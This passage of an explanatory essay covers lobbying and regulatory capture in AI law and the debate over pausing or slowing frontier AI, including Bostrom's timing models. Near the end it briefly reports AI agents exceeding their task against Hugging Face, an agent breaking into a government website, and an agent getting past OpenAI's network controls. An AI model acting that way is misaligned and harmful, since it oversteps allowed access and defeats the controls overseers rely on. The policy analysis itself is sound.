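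A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models used only internally.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose lead sponsor was Assemblyman Alex Bores. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, and she signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of its text with wording close to California's.

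| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million, $3 million for repeat offences |

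In both states, the rules moved in the direction most of the large developers wanted, away from letting an outsider stop a dangerous release. Losing the ban on unreasonably risky releases mattered more than the lower fines, because a court could have enforced the ban before anyone was hurt. Even the original $10 million fine would have equaled less than two hours of OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026, which is $50 billion, or about $1 million every ten minutes.

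It is harder to say how much of this the companies caused. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered models according to their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The objection was reasonable, and some academics with no stake in the large developers also opposed the bill. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report heavily emphasized transparency. The companies' campaign probably contributed to the veto, but nobody can tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without it.

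The case against New York's amendments is stronger. The legislature had already passed the original text, which needed only the governor's agreement, and the changes moved it toward what the industry had asked for. Hochul also had a public reason for them, since matching rules in two large states are easier to follow. About a week before she signed, President Trump had threatened states that regulate AI. The amended law kept the 72-hour deadline and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office may do more for safety than a ban nobody had the staff to enforce. The amendments look like weak capture at most, because New Yorkers are still better protected than they were before the law.

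### The European delay

Companies began lobbying over the EU AI Act long before it became law. In 2023, Mistral and other firms argued against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy took a similar position late in the negotiations. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had also tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computing-power threshold for the strictest duties. The campaign largely failed on the point that matters most for general AI, because the final law kept binding duties for the most capable models.

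A later campaign was more successful. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and it became law in July 2026. The new law postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

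Companies got most of the delay they asked for, but the Commission had another reason to grant it. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many national authorities were not ready to enforce the rules. The industry may be partly responsible for the late standards, since companies help write them, and one of Wei and colleagues' experts suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work. Evidence that they did would make a good case for capture. Without such evidence, slow institutions explain the delay about as well as lobbying does.

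The delay also left the duties of frontier developers unchanged, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. Birhane and colleagues noted that successive drafts of the code of practice for general-purpose models had weakened its human rights protections until they became optional, while the makers of the most advanced models still had to address the risk of losing control of them. The European evidence therefore suggests that AI companies have had more influence over rules on discrimination and privacy than over rules on catastrophic risks.

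### The campaign to override state laws

Many AI companies and investors want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters tried again through the annual defence bill that autumn, but failed. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the laws remained in force unless a court or Congress acted.

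The dispute was still unresolved after the November 2026 elections, when UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* described it as a key point of contention between the industry's campaign groups and their opponents. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which left supporters of an override only December to pass one with Republican majorities. Even then, an ordinary bill would have needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate.

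A single national rule isn't necessarily bad for the public. Fifty different incident forms would waste safety staff's time, and a strong federal law would also cover developers that avoid California. But overriding state laws without a federal replacement would remove the only binding American rules written for frontier developers. The industry's intent is clear in this case, and it has spent a lot of money on the campaign. The campaign has not led to capture so far, because Congress has not given the industry what it asked for. The 99 to 1 vote is good evidence that technology companies can lose badly when an issue attracts public attention.

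### The White House Accord

Whether the accord of September 2026 moved policy away from the public interest depends on what would have happened without it. It looks like capture because six powerful companies agreed to police themselves and will choose their own auditors. Its defenders can reply that no federal law required audits of frontier models before, so even a weak promise is an improvement. If Congress had been about to pass a binding law, the accord would look like a way to prevent it. But a binding law needed 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it, and Trump had favoured light rules since he took office in 2025.

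That preference also makes it hard to establish what role the companies played. Technology billionaires have spent heavily to win Trump's favour, but he might have offered the same terms even if the industry had given him nothing. On the public evidence, the accord is weak policy that suits the companies, but nobody has shown that it resulted from capture.

This could change in two ways. Lawmakers might treat the promises as a reason not to legislate, as some experts in Wei and colleagues' study expected of voluntary commitments. Or the auditors might become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. Rules on who may audit a developer could reduce the risk of auditors becoming too friendly.

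### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their executives and their investors paid for two opposing campaign networks in 2026. Leading the Future wants light national rules in place of state rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight, and Anthropic is its best-known backer. Both use super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

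Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with over $70 million in the bank, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. The fundraising total is the group's own figure. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, noted that the main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. The network has other arms, including a non-profit that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Scripps News reported that Public First Action, part of the rival network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

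Public First spent more than Leading the Future. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* put Public First's spending at over $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money went into Public First's campaign spending. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* links to a report that the company's donations cannot be used to influence elections, although most people had assumed they could. If the report is right, the donations may still have paid for other advocacy and left more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

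Both sums are small compared with other spending by technology billionaires. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, spent more than $445 million on the elections. He had many reasons besides AI, but a politician worried about offending a frontier developer has more to fear from him than from either network.

Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in Manhattan after sponsoring the RAISE Act. The group spent over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. In June he lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35% with most votes counted.

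Transformer gave several reasons to doubt that the industry's opposition caused Bores's defeat. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher was the favourite from the start. He had been Hochul's policy director, and both she and the retiring congressman endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put at least $10 million into supporting Lasher, which made the outside money on the two sides nearly equal.

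Bores's odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and sympathetic donors, which may have helped him, but they may also have stopped him from gaining more. These effects can't be separated using a single race. Lasher promised in his victory speech to take instructions from neither side.

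Leading the Future had aims beyond defeating one candidate. It appeared to be copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 as a warning to other politicians. Such a threat can work without changing any election result if legislators quietly drop their bills. Nobody has counted bills that legislators dropped out of fear, so the effect could be large or close to zero.

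In November, at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The comparison overstates Leading the Future's success, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written major AI laws in California and Colorado. The industry's spending often failed to win competitive races. For example, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

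Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries, where few people vote and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar. According to an analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, they spent a combined $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By November, association with the AI industry had become a liability. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in Texas and Ohio by campaigning against data centres. One of them was Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after the cryptocurrency industry helped remove him.

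Winning candidates do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Donors may still get a meeting with a politician whose vote they cannot change. NDTV Profit pointed out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it, since it has to get through two houses of Congress and past the president. The side that prefers no law therefore has the easier task when both sides spend the same amount.

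### Companies that ask for rules

The elections suggest that the AI industry was not united behind one policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called off a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after the Bores race because so many OpenAI employees objected. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a blueprint for government regulation in April 2026, as Semafor's *Debatable* noted, while Brockman was funding campaigns against people who wanted to regulate.

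Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks public fear has made it impossible for chief executives to oppose every rule. Their next best move, she said in the institute's *ai giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Wei and colleagues heard other explanations. One expert thought some companies sincerely care about public safety. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to copy what they already do, so that it costs them nothing and forces their rivals to catch up.

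A company's motives for proposing a rule matter less than they seem to. If it proposes outside audits because it expects to pass them more easily than its competitors, the public still gets the audits. To judge sincerity, officials can compare what the company requests with what it already does. A request for rules that would make the company change its behaviour is fairly good evidence of sincerity, but a company could have almost any motive for requesting rules it already follows.

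### From lobbying to danger

Corporate influence makes AI more dangerous only if it weakens rules in ways that lead companies to take more risk, which proof of capture alone would not show. The best evidence on whether weaker rules have this effect comes from mortgage lending before the financial crisis.

In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), the economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched American lenders' lobbying reports with records of the mortgages they made from 2000 to 2007. They focused on lobbying about the rules for mortgages and for securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells them to investors. Lenders that lobbied more on these subjects made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes, and such loans are harder to repay if the borrower loses income or faces an unexpected expense. These lenders also expanded faster, and the share of loans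 they sold to investors grew faster.

The results in 2008 were consistent with lobbying lenders having taken greater risks. Borrowers fell behind on their payments more often in areas where these lenders had grown quickly. The lenders' shares did unusually badly when the investment bank Bear Stearns needed rescuing in March and when Lehman Brothers collapsed in September, and unusually well when the government announced its bank bailout. They were also more likely to receive bailout money.

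The study shows that lobbying and risk-taking were correlated, but not that lobbying caused the risk-taking. Managers who had already decided to lend recklessly had more reason to fight strict rules, and managers who sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising might have both made risky loans and lobbied against strict rules. Igan and her colleagues also could not observe how each lobbying contact changed a rule. The savings banks that lost their supervisors when an office moved from Arkansas to Texas provide some evidence about cause. Their lobbying had nothing to do with the move, and they still took more risk once the checks stopped. Together, the two studies make it likely that an industry that succeeds in weakening its supervision will become more dangerous.

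Nobody could repeat the mortgage study for AI. The study compared thousands of lenders, but there are only about five American frontier developers, and all of them lobby. They also don't all lobby in the same direction. Anthropic has supported some stricter rules, and its spending alone would not distinguish it from a company that opposed them. Mortgage lenders could also expect a rescue, which encouraged them to take risks. A frontier developer might hope for a bailout if its investments failed, but not if it lost control of a system that no government could stop.

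### Rules that protect incumbents

Many critics of AI regulation fear the opposite, that the largest companies will welcome safety rules because rules that merely inconvenience them can put newcomers out of business. *Law Proofing the Future* argued that legislators who rush to protect people from technology may instead expose them to capture, especially in a fast-moving industry where a few companies hold most of the knowledge and resources.

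The cost of complying with regulation can put start-ups at a disadvantage to large AI developers. Suppose that tests, paperwork and lawyers cost a developer $5 million a year. That would be 0.01% of OpenAI's planned spending on computing power in 2026, but a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $20 million. Requiring companies to get a licence before training any model would be worse, because established developers could lobby over who got one.

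There is little sign that frontier AI companies have used regulation against competitors. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York adopted the same threshold, so start-ups avoid nearly all the costs. Only three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study raised this concern, and one of them thought it did not apply to billion-dollar training runs, because the price already keeps newcomers out. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would make the rules too weak. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which would be surprising if the bill had favored the largest developers.

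Accusing others of regulatory capture can also be a lobbying tactic. A short LessWrong entry, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses that name for industry interests who "cry 'regulatory capture' in order to oppose regulation". The accusation works well on people who distrust big companies and can persuade them to support the policy those companies prefer. A claim that safety rules protect incumbents needs the same evidence as any other claim of capture, including signs that the incumbents worked to get the rules.

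Ball added a danger that gets less attention, which is that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens would also lobby an AI regulator. They are numerous, respected and well organised, and they would have good reasons to ask for rules that slow the use of AI in their own fields. A regulator that gave in to them might keep a harmless AI legal assistant off the market while doing nothing about the risks inside a frontier laboratory. A narrow mandate would help to prevent this, because an office that may examine only severe dangers from the most capable models could do little to protect a profession from competition.

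## What timing means, and the arguments for later and for sooner

A profession that lobbies to keep AI out of its field might slow AI down, and so might a safety rule that requires longer testing. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on what gets slower, and people use "timing" to mean at least three different things.

### Arrival, pace and the pause before deployment

People who discuss the timing of AI may mean when general AI arrives, or how fast capability rises once it is near or past the dangerous range. They may also mean the chance to pause just before deployment, when a developer can study the finished system.

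One policy can move these in opposite directions. Suppose governments ban very large training runs for five years, but companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, each chip would be about 180 times as useful for AI at the end of the ban as at the start. Developers could then rush through several generations of models in the time that one takes now. The leader's rivals would also have had five years to catch up, so the leader could no longer afford to stop and test. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

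| | No ban | Five-year ban on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives | 2030 | 2033 |
| Time from the first dangerous systems to far more capable ones | 3 years | 6 months |
| The leader's lead, which limits how long it can pause alone | 8 months | 1 month |

This ban leaves much less time to deal with dangerous systems once they exist, although somebody who looks only at the arrival date would favour it. A ban that also limited chip production would shorten that time less. So might any ban that discouraged people from working on AI at all, since research would probably slow too.

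Usable delay is extra time that people spend reducing risk. If developers wait three years but spend two of them stockpiling chips, at most one year is usable.

### AI's doubling times and the EU's calendar

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have already done and timed. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

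In March 2026, METR corrected the method behind these figures, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The best models reached that level in the spring, so this measure can't show whether the fast trend has continued. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, unlike much skilled work. An employer would also not leave a model unsupervised on work where it succeeds only half the time.

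The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those during the negotiations, reached a deal in December 2023 and brought the Act into force on 1 August 2024. Under the original calendar, bans on a few uses applied from February 2025 and the duties of general-purpose model makers from August 2025. The power to enforce those duties was due to begin in August 2026, as were most rules for high-risk uses, with rules for AI inside regulated products following a year later. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules. The duties on frontier developers therefore became enforceable five years and three months after the proposal.

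In the last two years of that period, between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, the time horizon would have risen 13-fold at METR's slowest rate and 300-fold at its fastest. The size of the gap between AI and law therefore depends heavily on which trend one believes. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

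Laws do not have to change every time capability doubles, though. A duty to assess and reduce severe risks applies to next year's models as well as this year's, but one that depends on a fixed amount of computing power may soon cover the wrong models. Slow legislation does the most damage when legislators have to predict technical details.

### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British technology policy scholar David Collingridge, describes a dilemma. Early on, people could change a technology cheaply, but it is hard to predict what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem would be dust from untarred roads. He advised keeping decisions easy to reverse and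 preferring technologies whose faults show up quickly.

AI shows both sides of the dilemma. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Brittney Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei still considers the letter premature. He thought the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, so studying them for signs of dangerous behaviour was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

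By 2026 there was much more to study, but stopping had become much more expensive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the American stock market, and a record third of the country's wealth, were in shares tied to expectations about AI. A politician who slowed AI down now could shrink millions of pensions, whereas doing so in 2023 would have upset a few companies.

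The dilemma gives a reason to prefer slower progress to a later arrival. If general AI arrives ten years later but nothing resembling it exists until the last few months, people spend most of the decade ignorant of its faults. If capability rises slowly, they can learn from weaker systems before they depend on stronger ones.

### The case for later

The simplest argument for delay is that safety research takes time. If developers need four years to learn how to control a system but build it in two, they won't know how to control it when it is finished. Carlsmith thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. In his view, anyone who accepts that humanity needs a slowdown to survive some realistic scenarios, but rejects slowing down, is in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

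Many people who accept the argument still think a slowdown is impossible. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that societies restrain valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and the genetic modification of people, which hardly any country pursues seriously, even without a treaty among all of them. She also counted less dramatic measures as "slowing down", such as moving researchers from risky work to safer work, or halting one category of system until there is good evidence that it is safe. She complained that people treat any economic pressure as infinitely strong and any temporary delay as worthless, when both are limited and could be estimated.

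Her examples are better evidence that restraint is possible than that it would work for general AI. None of those technologies had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and few promised a military advantage. One example also shows that caution can do harm. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

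Carlsmith offered a different reason for hope. He argued that rivals may not be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if the first country rushes and wins, 60% if the second country wins, and 10% if both go slowly. If both go slowly, the world that follows is also somewhere between the one each side wants.

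Suppose the first country values its own victory at 1 and extinction at 0. If its rival rushes, it should rush too, because winning is worth 0.5 on average and losing is worth at most 0.4. If its rival goes slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome. Going slowly is therefore better if the country values that outcome above about 0.56. Each side then does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post.

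In a stag hunt, too, a government that expects its rival to cheat will rush, but an inspection scheme or a credible promise could change its mind. The payoffs depend on what each government believes. A leader who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will race regardless, so persuading governments that the danger is real may matter as much as a treaty.

Governments and the public also learn by watching. Australia began considering a duty to report AI incidents only after an AI agent broke into a government website. If AI developed more slowly, there would probably be more small accidents, and more public argument about them, before a large one became possible. People may still draw the wrong lessons, but they need time to investigate each event before the next if they are to learn anything from it.

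Carlsmith thinks limits on chips could sustain a slowdown for a few years, but a pause of several decades would require inspecting research itself, with surveillance he finds frightening. He calculated that if the leading developer stopped and a secret project with a tenth of its computing power kept improving its methods at the recent rate, the project would catch up in a little over two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it would take about four and a half years.

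He would spend those years mainly on alignment research, or work on making AI systems pursue what people intend. AI systems would do much of this research under supervision. Human researchers are few and slow, so a short pause that relied on them alone might achieve little. Others would use a pause to enhance human intelligence first, which he expects to take more than a decade.

### When extra time is worth most

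Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who studies risks from AI, approached the same question through what he calls a safety tax. This is the effort developers must put into safety, beyond the work of making a system capable, to keep the risk acceptable. The tax changes as AI improves.

He expects the tax to be fairly low when general AI first appears. A system about as clever as a person would struggle to gather an independent power base or secretly run a leading research laboratory, and its developer would be watching for attempts. He expects the tax to be highest for mildly to moderately superhuman systems, which could do enormous damage while the science of controlling them might still be immature. AI may also automate work on capability before work on safety, because a system's performance is easier to score than its trustworthiness. Later the tax should fall again, since researchers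 will have had practice and will have better theories and more capable AI to help them.

Suppose each generation of AI takes a year to build, and a developer facing competition can keep only ten people working on safety. If one generation needs five person-years of safety work, the developer need not slow down. If the next needs 40, the work will take ten people four years, so the developer must either wait three extra years or release the system before the work is done. Delaying the earlier generation by three years would have helped only if some of those 40 person-years could be done in advance.

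Cotton-Barratt was not very confident about where the safety tax peaks. His account assumes that people will still be able to correct mistakes with the first general AI, but a developer that ran millions of copies of such a system might lose that ability early. If he is right, governments should prepare now for a slowdown that they might not need for years. They should also speed up AI that helps with safety research and negotiation, since it could lower the tax or make it easier to meet.

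### The case for sooner

Delay can also add competitors, because a given capability becomes cheaper to build every year. Many more organisations may be able to build general AI in 2040 than in 2030, and the race model described earlier usually gave a higher chance of disaster with five teams than with two. An early arrival would also leave China less time to catch up, which might let American developers take more care. However, American developers are much closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese rivals, so this would not relieve the pressure they put on one another.

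Stored-up computing power, often called an overhang, is another reason to hurry. If developers keep training the largest models they can afford, capability rises gradually with the supply of chips. If they stop while the supply grows, the first developer to start again can make a sudden jump. This argument was stronger when AI used a small part of a fixed supply. Chip makers now build factories because AI companies place orders, so a long and credible pause would also reduce the stockpile. Some overhang already exists, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic together used no more than about a fifth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, and a government in a hurry could redirect many of the others.

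Institutions might also get worse during a delay. If Aguirre is right that they are increasingly weak, waiting ten years would put general AI in the hands of less competent governments. His evidence for a general decline is thin, but the American testing centre's loss of independence in 2026 makes it hard to assume that oversight can only improve.

The remaining argument for sooner is that people will die before the benefits arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many of the people who died during each year of delay could have been saved.

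### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expressed this argument mathematically. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only the interests of people alive now.

He assumed that the average living person has 40 years left (a 2.5% chance of dying each year). After a successful launch of superintelligence, everybody would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. This result depends on superintelligence reversing ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%.

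The choice is more interesting when waiting makes the launch safer. Suppose the risk falls by 10% of its current level every year, and call the current risk *P*. The effects of waiting, expressed as a yearly rate in years of life per person, are:

- A 2.5% chance of dying first, which forfeits a (1 − *P*) chance of another 1,400 years. The loss is 35(1 − *P*) years.
- A safer launch, which adds about 147*P* years.
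- The year of ordinary life spent waiting, which adds 1.

The loss equals the gains when the risk, *P*, is about 19%. It is better to wait while the risk is above that level and to launch once it falls below. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. The table, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay for other starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
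|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Slow progress on safety can shorten the best delay, because people die during the wait while safety barely improves. Very fast progress also shortens it, because the risk soon becomes low.

Few people would agree to a launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. The limit is so high partly because the basic model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40 years. Bostrom also tried versions in which each extra year matters less than the one before, but most of the delays in the middle of the table changed by only a year or two. Carlsmith objected that people don't organise their lives around maximising their chance of living for centuries, and that they may not be wrong to live this way.

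He also thought the 2.5% death rate was too high, since only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. The lower figure is better for a short delay, but over several decades the people alive today would grow old and their death rate would rise towards Bostrom's. Putting 0.75% into the same equation raises the best delay in the main example from 9.4 years to 20, and the right answer is probably somewhere in between.

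### Hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom's more detailed model separates the arrival date from the pause before deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the real system to study, then slow down as the easy improvements run out. In one scenario, general AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% or less after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, which is how long the fast progress lasts.

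If people could also choose when general AI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the five-year wait, build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summed up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The plan depends on the pause actually happening. With his figures, the risk at launch would be:

| | Pause for 1.3 years | No pause |
|---|---|---|
| General AI arrives now | 26% | 50% |
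| General AI arrives in five years | 20% | 39% |

People who hurry and then pause accept a little more risk than those who wait and then pause, in return for earlier benefits. But if they hurry and a competitor forces them to launch at once, they face the worst outcome in the table. Hurrying safely therefore depends on someone having the power to pause later. In late 2026 the leading developers are only months apart, so none can choose to wait long without losing its place. The American government can sometimes force a delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But the administration was restricting models with few rules and little transparency, so nobody can count on it to hold back an unsafe system long enough for developers to fix it.

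Bostrom also modelled repeated safety tests during the pause. In that model, a fixed launch date is worse than a rule that lets developers launch early after good results and makes them wait after bad ones. He noted that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

### If future generations count

Counting only living people leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Bostrom acknowledged this and left the wider question for later work. But he had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if they made extinction less likely.

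Carlsmith described how the calculation changes for humanity as a whole. The danger of waiting is then that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster might destroy civilisation before safe superintelligence could help to prevent it. Individual deaths no longer count against delay, because new people are born. He put the risk of such a disaster at about 0.1% a year. On that estimate, delay is worthwhile as long as each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, which he thought would be easy at first.

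If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic equation gives a best delay of 9.4 years and an acceptable risk at launch of 19%. Using 0.1% instead of 2.5% in the equation, and assuming that safe superintelligence would end the other dangers, raises the best delay to about 38 years and lowers the acceptable risk to just under 1%. If the other dangers are ten times as great, perhaps because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons, the best delay is about 17 years.

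Planning for exactly 38 years would be unwise, because safety research is unlikely to keep improving at the same rate for that long and few people believe governments could maintain a pause for decades. But the comparison explains why careful people disagree so strongly about timing. Two people with identical views about the technology can want launches almost 30 years apart if only one of them counts future generations.

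### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warned that his models treat timing as if somebody could simply choose it, and listed many ways a real pause could do harm. It could come too early and seem pointless, which would make people less willing to pause when it mattered. It could push development into secret projects or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could move the work from companies to armies, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Governments might need an intrusive system of control to enforce the pause, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

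These dangers vary with who pauses. Bostrom thought a pause was least risky when a leading developer used up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But this is also the shortest kind of pause. An international ban could last much longer, but it would need inspectors and a way to punish violators, and there would be nowhere left to continue the work if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

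### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several people building AI asked for more time in 2026. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic urged the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. The timing is a reason to check Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

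An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. It asked for the ability to slow down more than for an immediate slowdown. The letter sought government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Fortune reported that the tools were to include ways to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

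Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models because AI was speeding up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone far beyond their task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* set out his plan, in which each developer would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believed that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, testing and understanding how models work inside.

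The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei, but the two most important governments, those of the United States and China, did not. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese objection had some basis. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips away from China so that it could not pull ahead during a slowdown, and the Chinese government could see that as a request to stay behind.

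### What the companies did with the time

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September, after an agent got past its network controls, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped any testing or use that let them operate tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

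The companies' stated aim was mainly to put better safeguards around systems they already had. OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the August pause, and in September it promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. This counts as usable delay, but it is closer to repairing safeguards than to the alignment research that Amodei and Carlsmith had in mind. The August pause was evidently too short even for repairs, since the September escape came less than a month after the big training run had restarted. The pauses also did not slow frontier development much, as OpenAI released another flagship model in November.

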